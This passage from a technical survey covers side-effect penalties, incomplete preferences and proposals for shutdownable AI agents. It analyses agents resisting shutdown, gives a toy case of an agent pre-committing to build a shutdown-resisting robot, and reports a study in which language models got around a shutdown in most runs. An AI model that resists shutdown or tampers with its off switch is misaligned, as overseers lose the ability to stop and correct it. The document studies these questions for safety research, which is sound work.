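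Wellman and Doyle's definition rules out the shorter framing because that framing gives the same description to outcomes that differ in something the owner cares about. But a designer who has forgotten about the water can't check for this. A framing can also cause trouble when the list omits nothing, as the raincoat example showed.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, suggests describing the world by an enormous number of variables, in a section called "Twenty billion questions". Two worlds count as equivalent if they agree on all of these variables. The variables don't have to be things people care about, because their purpose is to reveal sweeping changes. Even if nobody thought to list the town's water, a change to it would show up in sales of bottled water, the number of baths taken and the color of the lawns. But making a single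 cup of coffee might also shift one of the twenty billion variables slightly. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore measure how far the expected world with the AI switched on differs from the expected world without it, instead of requiring the two to be the same. That allows small effects, but someone then has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, warns that such measures are probably sensitive to the choice of variables and of the distance measure between states. A 2023 review, *Low impact agency*, considers the approach promising in the medium term but finds that low impact is hard even to define.

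Another approach measures what a robot can still do after it has acted. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for each step:

reward − β × (average loss of reachability)

For every possible state of the world, the program compares how easily the robot can reach it now with how easily it could have reached it from the default. The penalty is the average loss over all states, with gains counted as zero. Suppose a room contains two vases, which the robot can break but not mend, and there are four possible states, which differ only in which vases are broken. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the robot can return to the default, assigns the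 maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so it gives a robot that has broken one vase no reason to spare the other.

Unlike the status quo rule, this method can allow necessary damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking a vase is greater than the reward for saving a few seconds, while the penalty for breaking eggs is less than the reward for the omelette. But β is an exchange rate between the task and everything else, so a large enough reward will always outweigh the penalty. The method is therefore a safer scalar objective that still has some of the usual weaknesses.

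Researchers have since extended it. Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals, on the theory that an action that affects many of them is likely to affect what people really want. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the penalty's fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it operates, and gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur. However, these measures require the state of the world to be observable. A robot can't measure its effect on the town's pipes, for example, if it can't see them. *AI Agents Should Be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) considers this a serious obstacle for advanced agents, whose surroundings are too complex and open-ended to observe in full.

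### A stated attribute with no upper limit

The preference "more coffee is better" has no upper limit. Even if the list includes the town's water, a million cups is better than a thousand as long as everything else on the list stays the same. A robot that keeps taking better options will look for increasingly clever ways to make coffee without changing anything on the list. The more coffee it makes, the more likely its methods are to affect something that isn't on the list.

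The owner can avoid this by stating a target. If she says that one cup is better than any other number, all else being equal, a1 beats a4 even when the designer has forgotten the water. A target doesn't remove the pressure entirely when outcomes are uncertain. A robot with a 99% chance of delivering one cup can raise that to 99.9%, perhaps by making a spare or guarding the beans, and the designer may not have listed everything these actions affect.

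Another safeguard is to limit the robot's capabilities. In Marklund and colleagues' model, limiting capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, even with a flawed objective.

### Defaults that are bad or keep changing

The argument for safety treats the default as a fixed point, but the world changes while the robot works. Krakovna and colleagues (in their 2018 paper) describe three possible defaults and test them in small simulated worlds:

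| Default | Bad behavior it can cause |
|---|---|
| The world as it was when the robot started | The robot takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it |
| The world as it would be if the robot had never acted | The robot saves a vase from falling off the belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt |
| The world as it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action | The robot may overlook effects that appear later |

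They call the first behavior interference and the second offsetting. In the sushi world, robots that used the starting state as the default, with a penalty for lost reachability or attainable utility, always interfered. In the vase world, a robot that used the second default with one common form of the reachability penalty always put the vase back. The third default avoided both problems, as long as the program also predicted what would happen next if the robot stopped acting.

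The status quo rule requires the same choice of default. If the default is the world as it was, eating the sushi changes the residual, and the robot may leave the default only for an outcome in which the sushi is still there. If the default is the world as it would have been had the robot done nothing, the robot has no reason to save the sushi.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) identifies a flaw in the third default. A robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door again. Under the third default, the robot compares the world with what will happen if it does nothing more. Once the door is open, that includes a broken vase, so the robot has no reason to close the door. Under the second default, it compares the world with what would have happened if it had stayed at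 home, so it closes the door. The paper therefore recommends the second default, which had led a robot to put the vase back on the belt. Closing the door and putting the vase back both undo the effect of an earlier action, and only the owner's wishes make the first right and the second wrong.

The 2020 paper also gives a new reason why side effects matter, which is that people may want the robot to do something else later. A robot that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The researchers therefore give the robot an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. On its own, this would encourage the robot to take food away from people, since some future task might require the food. To prevent this, the researchers compare the robot with a hypothetical second robot that has followed the default, and reward the first only for tasks that both could complete. They prove that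 in a world without chance events, the robot can't increase this extra reward by departing from the default, so the reward gives it no incentive to interfere.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a robot is driving along a winding road, the car will crash whenever the robot stops steering. The default outcome is therefore always a crash, and a penalty measured against a crash doesn't discourage the robot from spilling coffee in the car. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that "follow the road" would be a better default, but note that such a default is hard to define for all tasks at once.

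A bad default can make the status quo rule harmful too. Suppose a fire starts in the owner's garden shed, and she has said only that an intact shed is better than a burnt one, all else being equal. The robot would have to empty her fire extinguisher to save the shed. A full extinguisher is part of the residual, so the robot lets the shed burn. The 2020 paper replies that bad outcomes that occur by default are not side effects of the agent's actions, because the agent didn't cause them. This is a good answer if the aim is only to stop robots from causing disasters, but it doesn't address harm that they could have prevented.

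### Instructions as evidence about value

Russell treats the instruction "fetch some coffee" as evidence that coffee is worth more to the owner, all else being equal, than the robot would otherwise have expected, not as an objective to maximize. This explains why leaving other things alone is usually right. The robot may know very little about what the owner thinks of vases, money or neighbours, but this doesn't matter as long as it leaves them unchanged.

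He argues that this kind of noninterference is usually good because people have already shaped the world to suit their preferences. The vase is in the hall because the owner put it there and has walked around it ever since. Most changes a robot might make without knowing her preferences would be for the worse. By the same reasoning, a robot should be able to learn about her preferences by looking at her house.

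*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm. The robot sees the world at a single moment and assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in it for some time. For each set of preferences Alice might have, it calculates how likely her actions would have been to produce what it sees. It then adds the most likely preferences to the reward for its task. For example, an intact vase in the middle of a room that Alice often crosses suggests that she cares about it, because otherwise it would probably be broken by now.

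Shah and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones in small simulated worlds. One penalized every change in a listed feature, and the other penalized losing the ability to reach some states.

| Task | Penalize every change | Penalize lost reachability | Infer Alice's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| The same, with a toy train moving around a track | breaks the train | succeeds | succeeds |
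| Harvest apples without any instruction | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries without any instruction | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice would never have passed | succeeds | succeeds | breaks the vase |

The broken train shows what can go wrong when a robot tries to hold everything else equal in a changing world. The robot stepped on the train to keep it in place. The method that inferred Alice's preferences did better because it could learn something about what she wanted from the fact that the train still worked, but not from the train's position. Krakovna and colleagues had expected this method to interfere in changing environments because it learns from the starting state, but it didn't here.

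The last row shows its main weakness. Alice's route never went near the vase, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it. The robot avoided this problem when it had no information about where Alice had started and so had to consider more routes. The results also depend on how long the robot assumes Alice has been acting. If it overestimates the time, it becomes more confident that she wants the vase intact, but it may infer that she doesn't care about apples because she has picked only two in that time.

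Some of what people value isn't the result of their actions. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it. This hardly matters for a household robot, but it could matter a great deal for a more powerful system. The method also relied on features chosen by the researchers and complete knowledge of how the simulated world worked. Because it adds the inferred preferences to the task reward, the result is again a scalar objective, in which enough task reward can outweigh the preference for keeping the vase intact.

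*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends the method to simulated robots with more complicated movements. It uses neural networks to infer what must have happened before the observed state, in some cases from a single state. The paper concludes that such information can't completely replace explicit rewards. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), household agents first watch what a person does and summarize it as a plain-language rule, such as "peel apples before serving", and only then plan. Because the rule is in plain language, its owner can read and correct it.

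### Comparison with uncertainty about a scalar objective

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell proposes that AI systems should maximize human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Such a system has a scalar objective but doesn't know exactly which one. He lists results showing that, in simplified models, the system has an incentive to let people switch it off, or at least no incentive to prevent them, and generally avoids changing things whose value it doesn't know. An all-else-equal robot under the status quo rule often behaves the same way. For instance, it leaves the off switch alone if a working switch is part of the residual.

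The two designs differ in a simple example. Suppose a cup of coffee is worth 1 to the owner and the vase is worth either 10 or 0. The robot can make one cup at home, rush and bring three cups but break the vase, or first ask about the vase, which reduces the total value by 0.5.

| Chance that the vase is worth ten cups | One cup at home | Rush | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
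| 10% | 1 | 2 | 2.3 |

The uncertain robot asks in both cases. If the owner can't be reached, it makes one cup at home in the first case and breaks the vase in the second. If rushing brought 100 cups, it would break the vase in both. The all-else-equal robot makes one cup at home in both cases, however much coffee rushing would bring, and asks only if the designer has told it to.

The uncertain robot's caution also depends on its expectations. If it thought the owner was as likely to want the vase broken as to want it intact, and by as much, it would expect breaking the vase to make the owner no worse off on average. To be cautious, it needs some evidence that people mostly want things as they are, which Russell provides in his argument about noninterference. The uncertainty also stops protecting people once the robot can't learn any more. As Russell points out, a robot that can never resolve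 its uncertainty can average over the possible objectives, so it might as well be maximizing one definite objective.

When the robot can learn, however, it can make trades that an all-else-equal robot can't. In an example from Russell's slides, a woman values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, but the robot doesn't know this. She first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that she much prefers staples and makes 90 of them, for a total value of $46.92. If she instead makes one of each, she shows the robot that she values them about equally, and it makes 50 of each, for a total of $51. An all-else-equal robot that knows only that more paperclips and more staples are better would have no reason to prefer any of the robot's three options.

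Both designs rely on the robot to ask good questions, and current systems don't always learn to ask them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes small language-model agents that learned from examples of mistakes. None of the trained versions learned to ask when it wasn't clear which contact a user meant. Other researchers had found that agents need examples of good clarifying questions.

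Both designs also depend on which attributes the robot uses to describe the world. If the town's water isn't one of them, an all-else-equal robot can divert it without changing the residual. A robot with an uncertain objective has no reason to ask about the water either, because none of the objectives it considers gives the water any value.

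## Whether an agent's preferences can stay incomplete

All-else-equal preferences protect what the owner forgot to mention only while the robot leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. An agent that makes many choices in a row may have a reason to rank those pairs, because a series of choices that its preferences permit can leave it worse off by its own ranking.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

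Suppose the robot has ordered a coffee from the café for €4. It can cancel the order for free and grind beans at home instead, which wakes the neighbours. If it then reorders the coffee, the café charges €4.10. Call the original order A, the more expensive order A− and grinding B. The owner prefers A to A−. She can't rank B against either order, because a ten-cent difference doesn't determine how much the neighbours' sleep is worth to her.

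1. The robot holds A and may switch to B. Neither is better, so the undominated rule permits the switch.
2. The robot holds B and may switch to A−. Again neither is better, and the rule permits the switch.
3. The robot ends up with A−, the coffee it started with at a higher price.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses sequences of this kind to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness.

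This pump is weaker than the one used on the stamp collector, because she preferred every exchange she paid for, whereas the robot could have kept A or stayed with B without acting against any preference. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen calls such a pump "non-forcing" and shows that agents without cycles in their preferences are safe from forcing pumps. The status quo rule also blocks non-forcing pumps, since the robot never leaves A for B under it, but it makes the robot pass up many changes its owner would welcome.

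Petersen proposes a less restrictive rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent looks ahead, compares whole plans and follows one that no other available plan beats. If several ways of continuing are acceptable later, it rules out any that were unacceptable at the outset. When the café offers A−, both B and A− are acceptable. But at the outset only B was, because A was available and better than A−, so the robot stays with B.

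An agent that follows this rule never carries out a plan that is worse than another plan it could have chosen. Petersen proves this for known outcomes and for chance events whose probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent plans by backward induction, working from the last choice to the first, the result holds without that restriction.

Oddly, the rule forbids a robot that has given up A from taking A−, but allows another robot with the same preferences to take it if that robot never had the chance of A. Thornley (2025) says in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that Gustafsson's case against sticking to a plan in this way relies on the premise that the past shouldn't affect a rational agent's preferences between its present options. Thornley replies that an engineer needs to know only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, which it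 clearly can.

### Does the rule complete the preferences?

In the discussion of Petersen's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the rule just fills the gaps in the agent's preferences at the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had a complete ranking that favors that plan.

Petersen replies that no single ranking predicts what such an agent will do. Let A+ be a cheaper version of A, so that the agent prefers A+ to A. Offered A, A+ and B, the agent may pick B today and A+ tomorrow, so it has no fixed preference between those two. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer B to A and never pick A over B, but it sometimes does. Another commenter replies that some complete ranking can still explain any particular course of action, so a developer who likes the behavior could build an agent with that ranking instead of one with incomplete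 preferences.

Petersen is right about prediction, but Wentworth is concerned with what the agent does after it settles on a plan. A robot that happens to choose a plan in which nobody presses its off switch might then defend that plan. Petersen agrees that having several permitted plans isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown.

Some gaps in an agent's preferences close when it meets choices it didn't foresee. If the robot learns of the €4.10 offer only after it has switched to B, an extended version of the rule still forbids A−, so the robot has to treat B as better than A−. Petersen proves that this process has a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. Then the agent always remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes.

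The owner's preferences over her original errand don't meet this condition. Grind and Buy are both comparable with Rush but not with each other, so the three options can't be divided into such classes. The condition holds for the single statement "more coffee is better, all else being equal", which ranks two outcomes exactly when they share a residual.

### A contract between two subagents

In their 2023 post *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different reason to expect gaps in an agent's preferences to close. They model an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each of which has a complete ranking and can veto any change. Wentworth summarizes the argument in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*.

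Suppose two subagents share a pizza every evening. Their utilities are as follows.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Subagent 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a committee has two subagents, and either can veto a swap. Both rank pepperoni above mushroom, but Subagent 1 ranks anchovy last and Subagent 2 ranks it first, so the committee has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. On half of the evenings a mushroom pizza arrives, and the driver offers to swap it for anchovy. On the other half an anchovy pizza arrives, and the driver offers to swap it for pepperoni. Subagent 1 vetoes the swap to anchovy, and Subagent 2 vetoes the swap to pepperoni. If each subagent scores its first choice 2, its second 1 and its third 0, Subagent 1 averages 0.5 and Subagent 2 averages 1.

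If they agree in advance to accept both swaps, they still eat anchovy on half the evenings, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on the other half. Their averages rise to 1 and 1.5. The committee now trades mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, as a single agent that maximizes the sum in the last row would.

The two offers needn't be equally common. If mushroom arrives on 80% of evenings, the subagents can accept anchovy on a random quarter of those evenings and accept pepperoni whenever it is offered. They then have mushroom 60% of the time, anchovy 20% and pepperoni 20%. Anchovy's share is the same as without any swaps, and pepperoni has again replaced some of the mushroom.

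The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The agent would otherwise judge each offer separately and veto any swap between incomparable options.
- It can bind itself before it knows which offer will come. Once a mushroom pizza has arrived, Subagent 1 would rather break the agreement.
- It can predict how often each offer will come, at least roughly.
- It evaluates a gamble by the expected utility of each subagent.

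Under the last assumption, Petersen's rule doesn't prevent the swaps. Accepting both swaps is better for each subagent than refusing both, so a planner that avoids dominated plans will make at least one trade between toppings it can't compare. Some of the gap remains, because the planner may accept either one swap or both.

Wentworth points out that an agent could press its own shutdown button in some situations and block it in others, with no change in the overall chance of shutdown, to get better results while it runs. People would then no longer decide when the button is pressed, which would defeat the purpose of an off switch.

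Thornley objects that the contract argument applies to the veto rule, and that developers can choose another rule. He also argues that an agent can be trained to prefer accepting shutdown to resisting it, and that filling gaps in an agent's preferences adds new preferences without reversing existing ones. Petersen adds that a committee isn't the same as a single agent with incomplete preferences, but concedes that collusion would be a major obstacle to building an agent out of subagents.

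### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Wentworth and Thornley agree on why gaps in an agent's preferences would help with shutdown. The agent should spend resources to get better results while it runs, but it should spend nothing to make shutdown come earlier or later. Improving the results therefore mustn't make it prefer a longer run to a shorter one. Clara's choice between law and music shows the same pattern under the small-improvement test, and no scalar objective can reproduce it.

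Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is a possible "life" of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so the agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A large enough raise would make Clara choose law, but no improvement to a trajectory, however large, would make this agent prefer it to one of a different length.

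Thornley compares the condition with the philosopher Ralf Bader's view that populations are comparable only if they contain the same number of people. Although Thornley presents it differently, the condition also has the form of an all-else-equal preference, in which more paperclips are better when length is equal. In Doyle and Wellman's terms, the trajectories of each length form an equivalence class. The preference protects only people's ability to stop the agent, because length is the only thing the comparison holds fixed. Between two trajectories of the same length, an agent that wants paperclips may still prefer the one in which it turns the town into paperclips.

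### Ignoring the probability of shutdown

Real agents choose between lotteries over trajectories. A competent agent gives every possible trajectory length some probability, however small, so the lotteries it compares have the same possible lengths. A misaligned agent that cares only about paperclips might have to choose between allowing shutdown and using a paperclip's worth of resources to resist it.

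| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it could run before shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent allows it.

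The general theorem says that the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the possible lengths, Xᵢ is what X yields if the length turns out to be i, and uᵢ gives its expected utility. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so the agent acts as if it couldn't affect them. The theorem requires the following conditions:

- The agent has no preference between lotteries that have no possible lengths in common. Thornley derives this from the condition on trajectories and three further assumptions.
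- If the agent has no preference among several results, it won't pay to make some of them more likely than others. For example, someone who has no preference among five ice cream flavors won't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one.
- For each length, the agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and so have a utility function. The designer sets the scales of these functions relative to one another.
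- Preferences are transitive and satisfy a weak form of independence. If X and Y give each length the same probability, mixing both with the same third lottery neither creates nor removes indifference between them.

The first two conditions already imply that the agent won't pay to shift probability between lengths. They don't settle cases where one option is better for one length and worse for another. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can take $1 now, or invest and receive $3 later if it is still running. Early shutdown gives totals of $1 and $0, and late shutdown gives $1 and $3. The remaining conditions favor the investment, as follows:

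1. Write the investment as (0, 3), with its value under early shutdown first, and taking the dollar as (1, 1). Consider a third lottery, (0, 2.5), with both lengths equally likely. The investment is better than this lottery for one length and equal for the other, so the agent prefers the investment.
2. Move 1.25 units of utility from late to early shutdown. This gives (1.25, 1.25). Because the two utility functions share a scale, the agent is indifferent between this lottery and (0, 2.5).
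3. The new lottery is better than (1, 1) for both lengths. By transitivity, the agent prefers the investment to the dollar.

To conclude that the agent never resists shutdown, Thornley adds the undominated rule and the assumption that resisting always sets back the agent's goals at least slightly. The second assumption is nearly always true, since resisting takes time and energy that the agent could use for its goals. One exception is an agent that builds a factory on top of the off switch because the site is convenient. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

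Thornley acknowledges that the theorem implies the agent's preferences are complete once it is in use, because every real choice is between lotteries with the same possible lengths, and the agent has a complete ranking of those. The gaps in its preferences matter during training, when the agent learns through them to ignore the probability of shutdown. The finished agent maximizes the sum in the theorem, which is a scalar objective.

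The agent's incomplete preferences are unusual because they violate the full independence axiom. The theorem that represents incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions therefore doesn't apply to them. If it did, one of those functions could assign so much utility to long lives that Resist scored higher than Allow, and the agent would then have no preference between the two. The condition on what the agent will give up to shift probabilities rules this out.

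### Training experiments

Standard reinforcement learning tends to remove random choice. If an agent can always see its situation, at least one of its best policies is deterministic, and an agent that follows that policy has complete preferences by Thornley's definition. Thornley and his coauthors therefore lower the reward when the agent repeatedly chooses the same length, and prevent it from seeing or remembering the lengths it chose before.

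A small calculation shows why this works. Suppose an agent goes through ten episodes and can end each one early or late. The reward for an episode starts at 1 and falls by 10% for every previous episode of the same length. An agent that always ends late earns 6.5 in total, while one that chooses at random with equal odds earns 8.0 on average. Alternating would earn slightly more, 8.2, but the agent can't alternate unless it remembers its last choice.

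*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* tests the method on simple reinforcement learning agents, and Thornley reports that it works well on them. This shows that the reward can produce the pattern in simple agents, but not that a capable agent would keep the pattern when it could plan around shutdown.

### Objections to the proposal

An agent that ignores its effect on the probability of shutdown can be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Working carries a 1% risk of shutdown before then, and stealing carries a 99% risk. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing,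 since it won't resist, but this helps little if the first reckless act does irreversible damage.

The agent can also gain from arranging in advance to resist shutdown in some cases. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether its last step earns $3 or nothing. If the toss awards the $3, people will probably shut the agent down before that step. The agent can build a robot that will resist the shutdown in that case. This raises its expected earnings given late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33, and leaves its earnings given early shutdown at $2. Thornley's agent therefore builds the robot if the cost is low enough. As with the pizza contract, the agent commits, before it learns the outcome, to something it would refuse to do afterwards. Thornley expects such commitments to be costly and easy for people to notice.

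Resisting shutdown can also give an agent evidence of its own power. If it resists and survives, it may conclude that it is powerful and can make many paperclips. If it expects ten paperclips in that case instead of two, resisting yields a total of 0 with early shutdown and 10 with late shutdown, while allowing shutdown yields 1 and 3, so resisting has the higher sum. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

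A commenter on an earlier version of the proposal, *The shutdown problem*, objects that it relies on very unlikely possibilities. A length with a probability of one in a million can count as much as one that is almost certain, unless the designer scales down the utilities for the unlikely length. The agent may then plan largely for a future in which people never try to stop it. The commenter argues that if developers could make an AI care about such remote possibilities, they could solve the safety problem more simply, for example by training it to do what people would have wanted in the unlikely event that humanity had agreed to wait for a full solution before building AI.

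In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", a loss of performance that developers accept in return for safety. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown, and Thorstad finds gaps in the existing arguments that they would resist strongly. One of these arguments is a theorem by Thornley, which states that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found in the street than leave it, yet drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep running but still prefer to stop when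 asked.

### Strict priority for the shutdown instruction

Benavoli and colleagues build on a similar idea. They assume that the owner's preference about shutdown doesn't depend on the robot's task, and vice versa, so total utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. If the shutdown part is also the same whatever the owner says, the robot either always favors shutting down or always favors staying on. Her preference about shutdown must therefore depend on her instruction, so that she wants the robot off when she says "shut down" and on when she says "don't shut down".

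Even then, adding the value of obedience to the value of the task does not ensure that the robot obeys. If obeying the instruction is worth 10, the robot obeys when finishing its task is worth 3 but evades the instruction when finishing is worth 12. A sufficiently valuable task can outweigh any finite value for obedience, so Benavoli and colleagues give the instruction strict priority. The robot compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties.

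This solution needs no gaps in the robot's preferences about shutdown, because a strict priority order can be complete. Benavoli and colleagues instead defend incompleteness on the grounds that people can't always compare the options a robot asks them about. Their order also directly addresses the reckless agent's disregard for human wishes, at least once someone has given an instruction. But under uncertainty it has the usual fault of strict priorities. A robot that ranks obedience first will give up any amount of useful work for a tiny reduction in the chance of disobeying.

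The designer must also define evasion. Thornley points out that an agent can avoid shutdown by satisfying its user or by manipulating them, and that only human preferences make the first acceptable and the second unacceptable. Neutrality about length is simpler to specify because it doesn't require this distinction. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that preferences that change with the instruction are hard to learn from data.

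Experiments with language models give some idea of how well a stated priority works. In a study that Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

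Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt explained that they could comply by requesting the next problem as usual. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions. In any case, a sentence in a prompt is only a request for strict priority, and the remaining 2% shows that a model's choices won't always follow that priority.

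### Measured completeness in language models

Developers who want an agent with incomplete preferences may have to work against a trend toward completeness in larger models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), language models chose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models' preferences were more transitive (their choices contained fewer cycles) and more complete (they chose more confidently across a wide range of outcomes). A single utility ranking also described their choices better.

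The study treats each outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing A over B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This method can fit a pattern that looks like incomparability. Suppose a model, like Clara, can't choose between law and music, and a raise in law makes no difference. Give law a mean of 0, law with the raise a mean of 1, and both a standard deviation of 0.2. Give music a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The formula predicts that the model chooses law over music 48% of the time and law with the raise over music 52% of the time, but law with the raise over plain law more than 99.9% of the time. A good fit is therefore compatible with a gap.

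A model's confidence in its choices doesn't show whether its preferences are complete either. A model that has to name one of two options may consistently favor one because of the option's wording or position. A model that splits its answers evenly may be indifferent between the options or may find them incomparable.

Later work confirms this consistency but questions whether it predicts behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. The small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 93.6%, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 at 93.4%. But the preferences failed to act as incentives, so a model's consistent choices may reveal little about what it will work for.

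*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a "completeness index" that measures the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu, rather than whether the model's preferences are complete. A model that answered "A" or "B" by tossing a coin would get a perfect score. Under the study's assumptions, a model that is indifferent and has no bias towards the first option would give each label half of the probability, but a model for which the options are incomparable might do the same.

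A small-improvement test on both sides would be more informative. Researchers could add a raise to the music career as well and check whether the model reliably prefers the better-paid version of each career while still splitting its answers between careers. The bell-curve method couldn't fit that pattern. It would need a large variance for both versions of the music career to explain the split between careers, and would then wrongly predict that the model often picks the worse-paid music career over the better-paid one.

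## Learning incomplete preferences from people

A robot usually has to learn its owner's preferences from her answers and choices, and a compact format makes this easier. A CP-net with 20 yes-or-no attributes, each with at most two parents, needs at most 80 table rows to cover more than a million outcomes. The main difficulty is that the robot doesn't know in advance which attributes depend on which.

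### Learning a CP-net by asking questions

*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) describes a learner that can ask a person two kinds of question. It can ask whether one outcome is better than another. It can also propose a whole network and ask whether it is right, and the person either agrees or names a pair of outcomes that the network gets wrong. The person doesn't have to read the network to do this, because correcting the behavior of a robot that acts on it has the same effect.

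In one example, a robot lays out evening clothes for Susan, who prefers a red shirt if her jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. One evening it offers a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt, and she changes into the red shirt. The robot concludes that red is better. Next time only the white trousers are clean, so it offers them with the black jacket and the red shirt, and she changes into the white one. The robot now has to find out which other garment explains why her preference about shirts changed. It asks about an outfit that takes half its garments from each evening, which halves the number of garments that could be responsible. One more question identifies the trousers as the garment that made the difference.

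With 20 attributes, such a search takes at most five questions for each arrow in the network. The largest acyclic network with at most two parents per attribute has 75 rows and 37 arrows. Koriche and Zanuttini's method learns it from at most 185 comparisons and 113 checks of the whole network. The number of questions grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes Susan doesn't care about, so the robot can start with a long list of attributes.

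Corrections alone are not enough for efficient learning. Suppose there are 1,024 attributes, and Susan's preference about shirts reverses only when ten of the others all have particular values. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. Koriche and Zanuttini prove that she could answer every proposed network with a truthful correction that rules out only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so any method that learns all such networks efficiently must also ask about pairs it chooses.

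Their robot also shows how easily a learner can mistake a lack of corrections for a lack of preference. It creates a table for an attribute only after a correction involves that attribute, and it chooses arbitrary values for attributes without tables. If Susan is always in too much of a hurry to change her hat, the robot keeps choosing hats at random.

*The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) uses only comparisons, since few people could check a whole network, and restricts them to pairs that differ in one attribute. A shopper may struggle to choose between two laptops that each have a feature the other lacks, but can more easily compare two that differ in only one feature.

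If each attribute has at most one parent, the robot asks about each attribute in two situations that differ in everything else. The attribute has no parent if the answers agree, and otherwise a halving search finds the parent. When two parents are possible, the test situations must include all four combinations of values for every pair of other attributes. Eight situations are enough for 20 attributes. The method needs at most the following numbers of questions.

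| Parents per attribute | Every row filled | Some rows may be empty |
|---|---|---|
| At most one | 135 | 270 |
| At most two | 345 | 690 |
| No limit | 10,485,760 | 20,971,520 |

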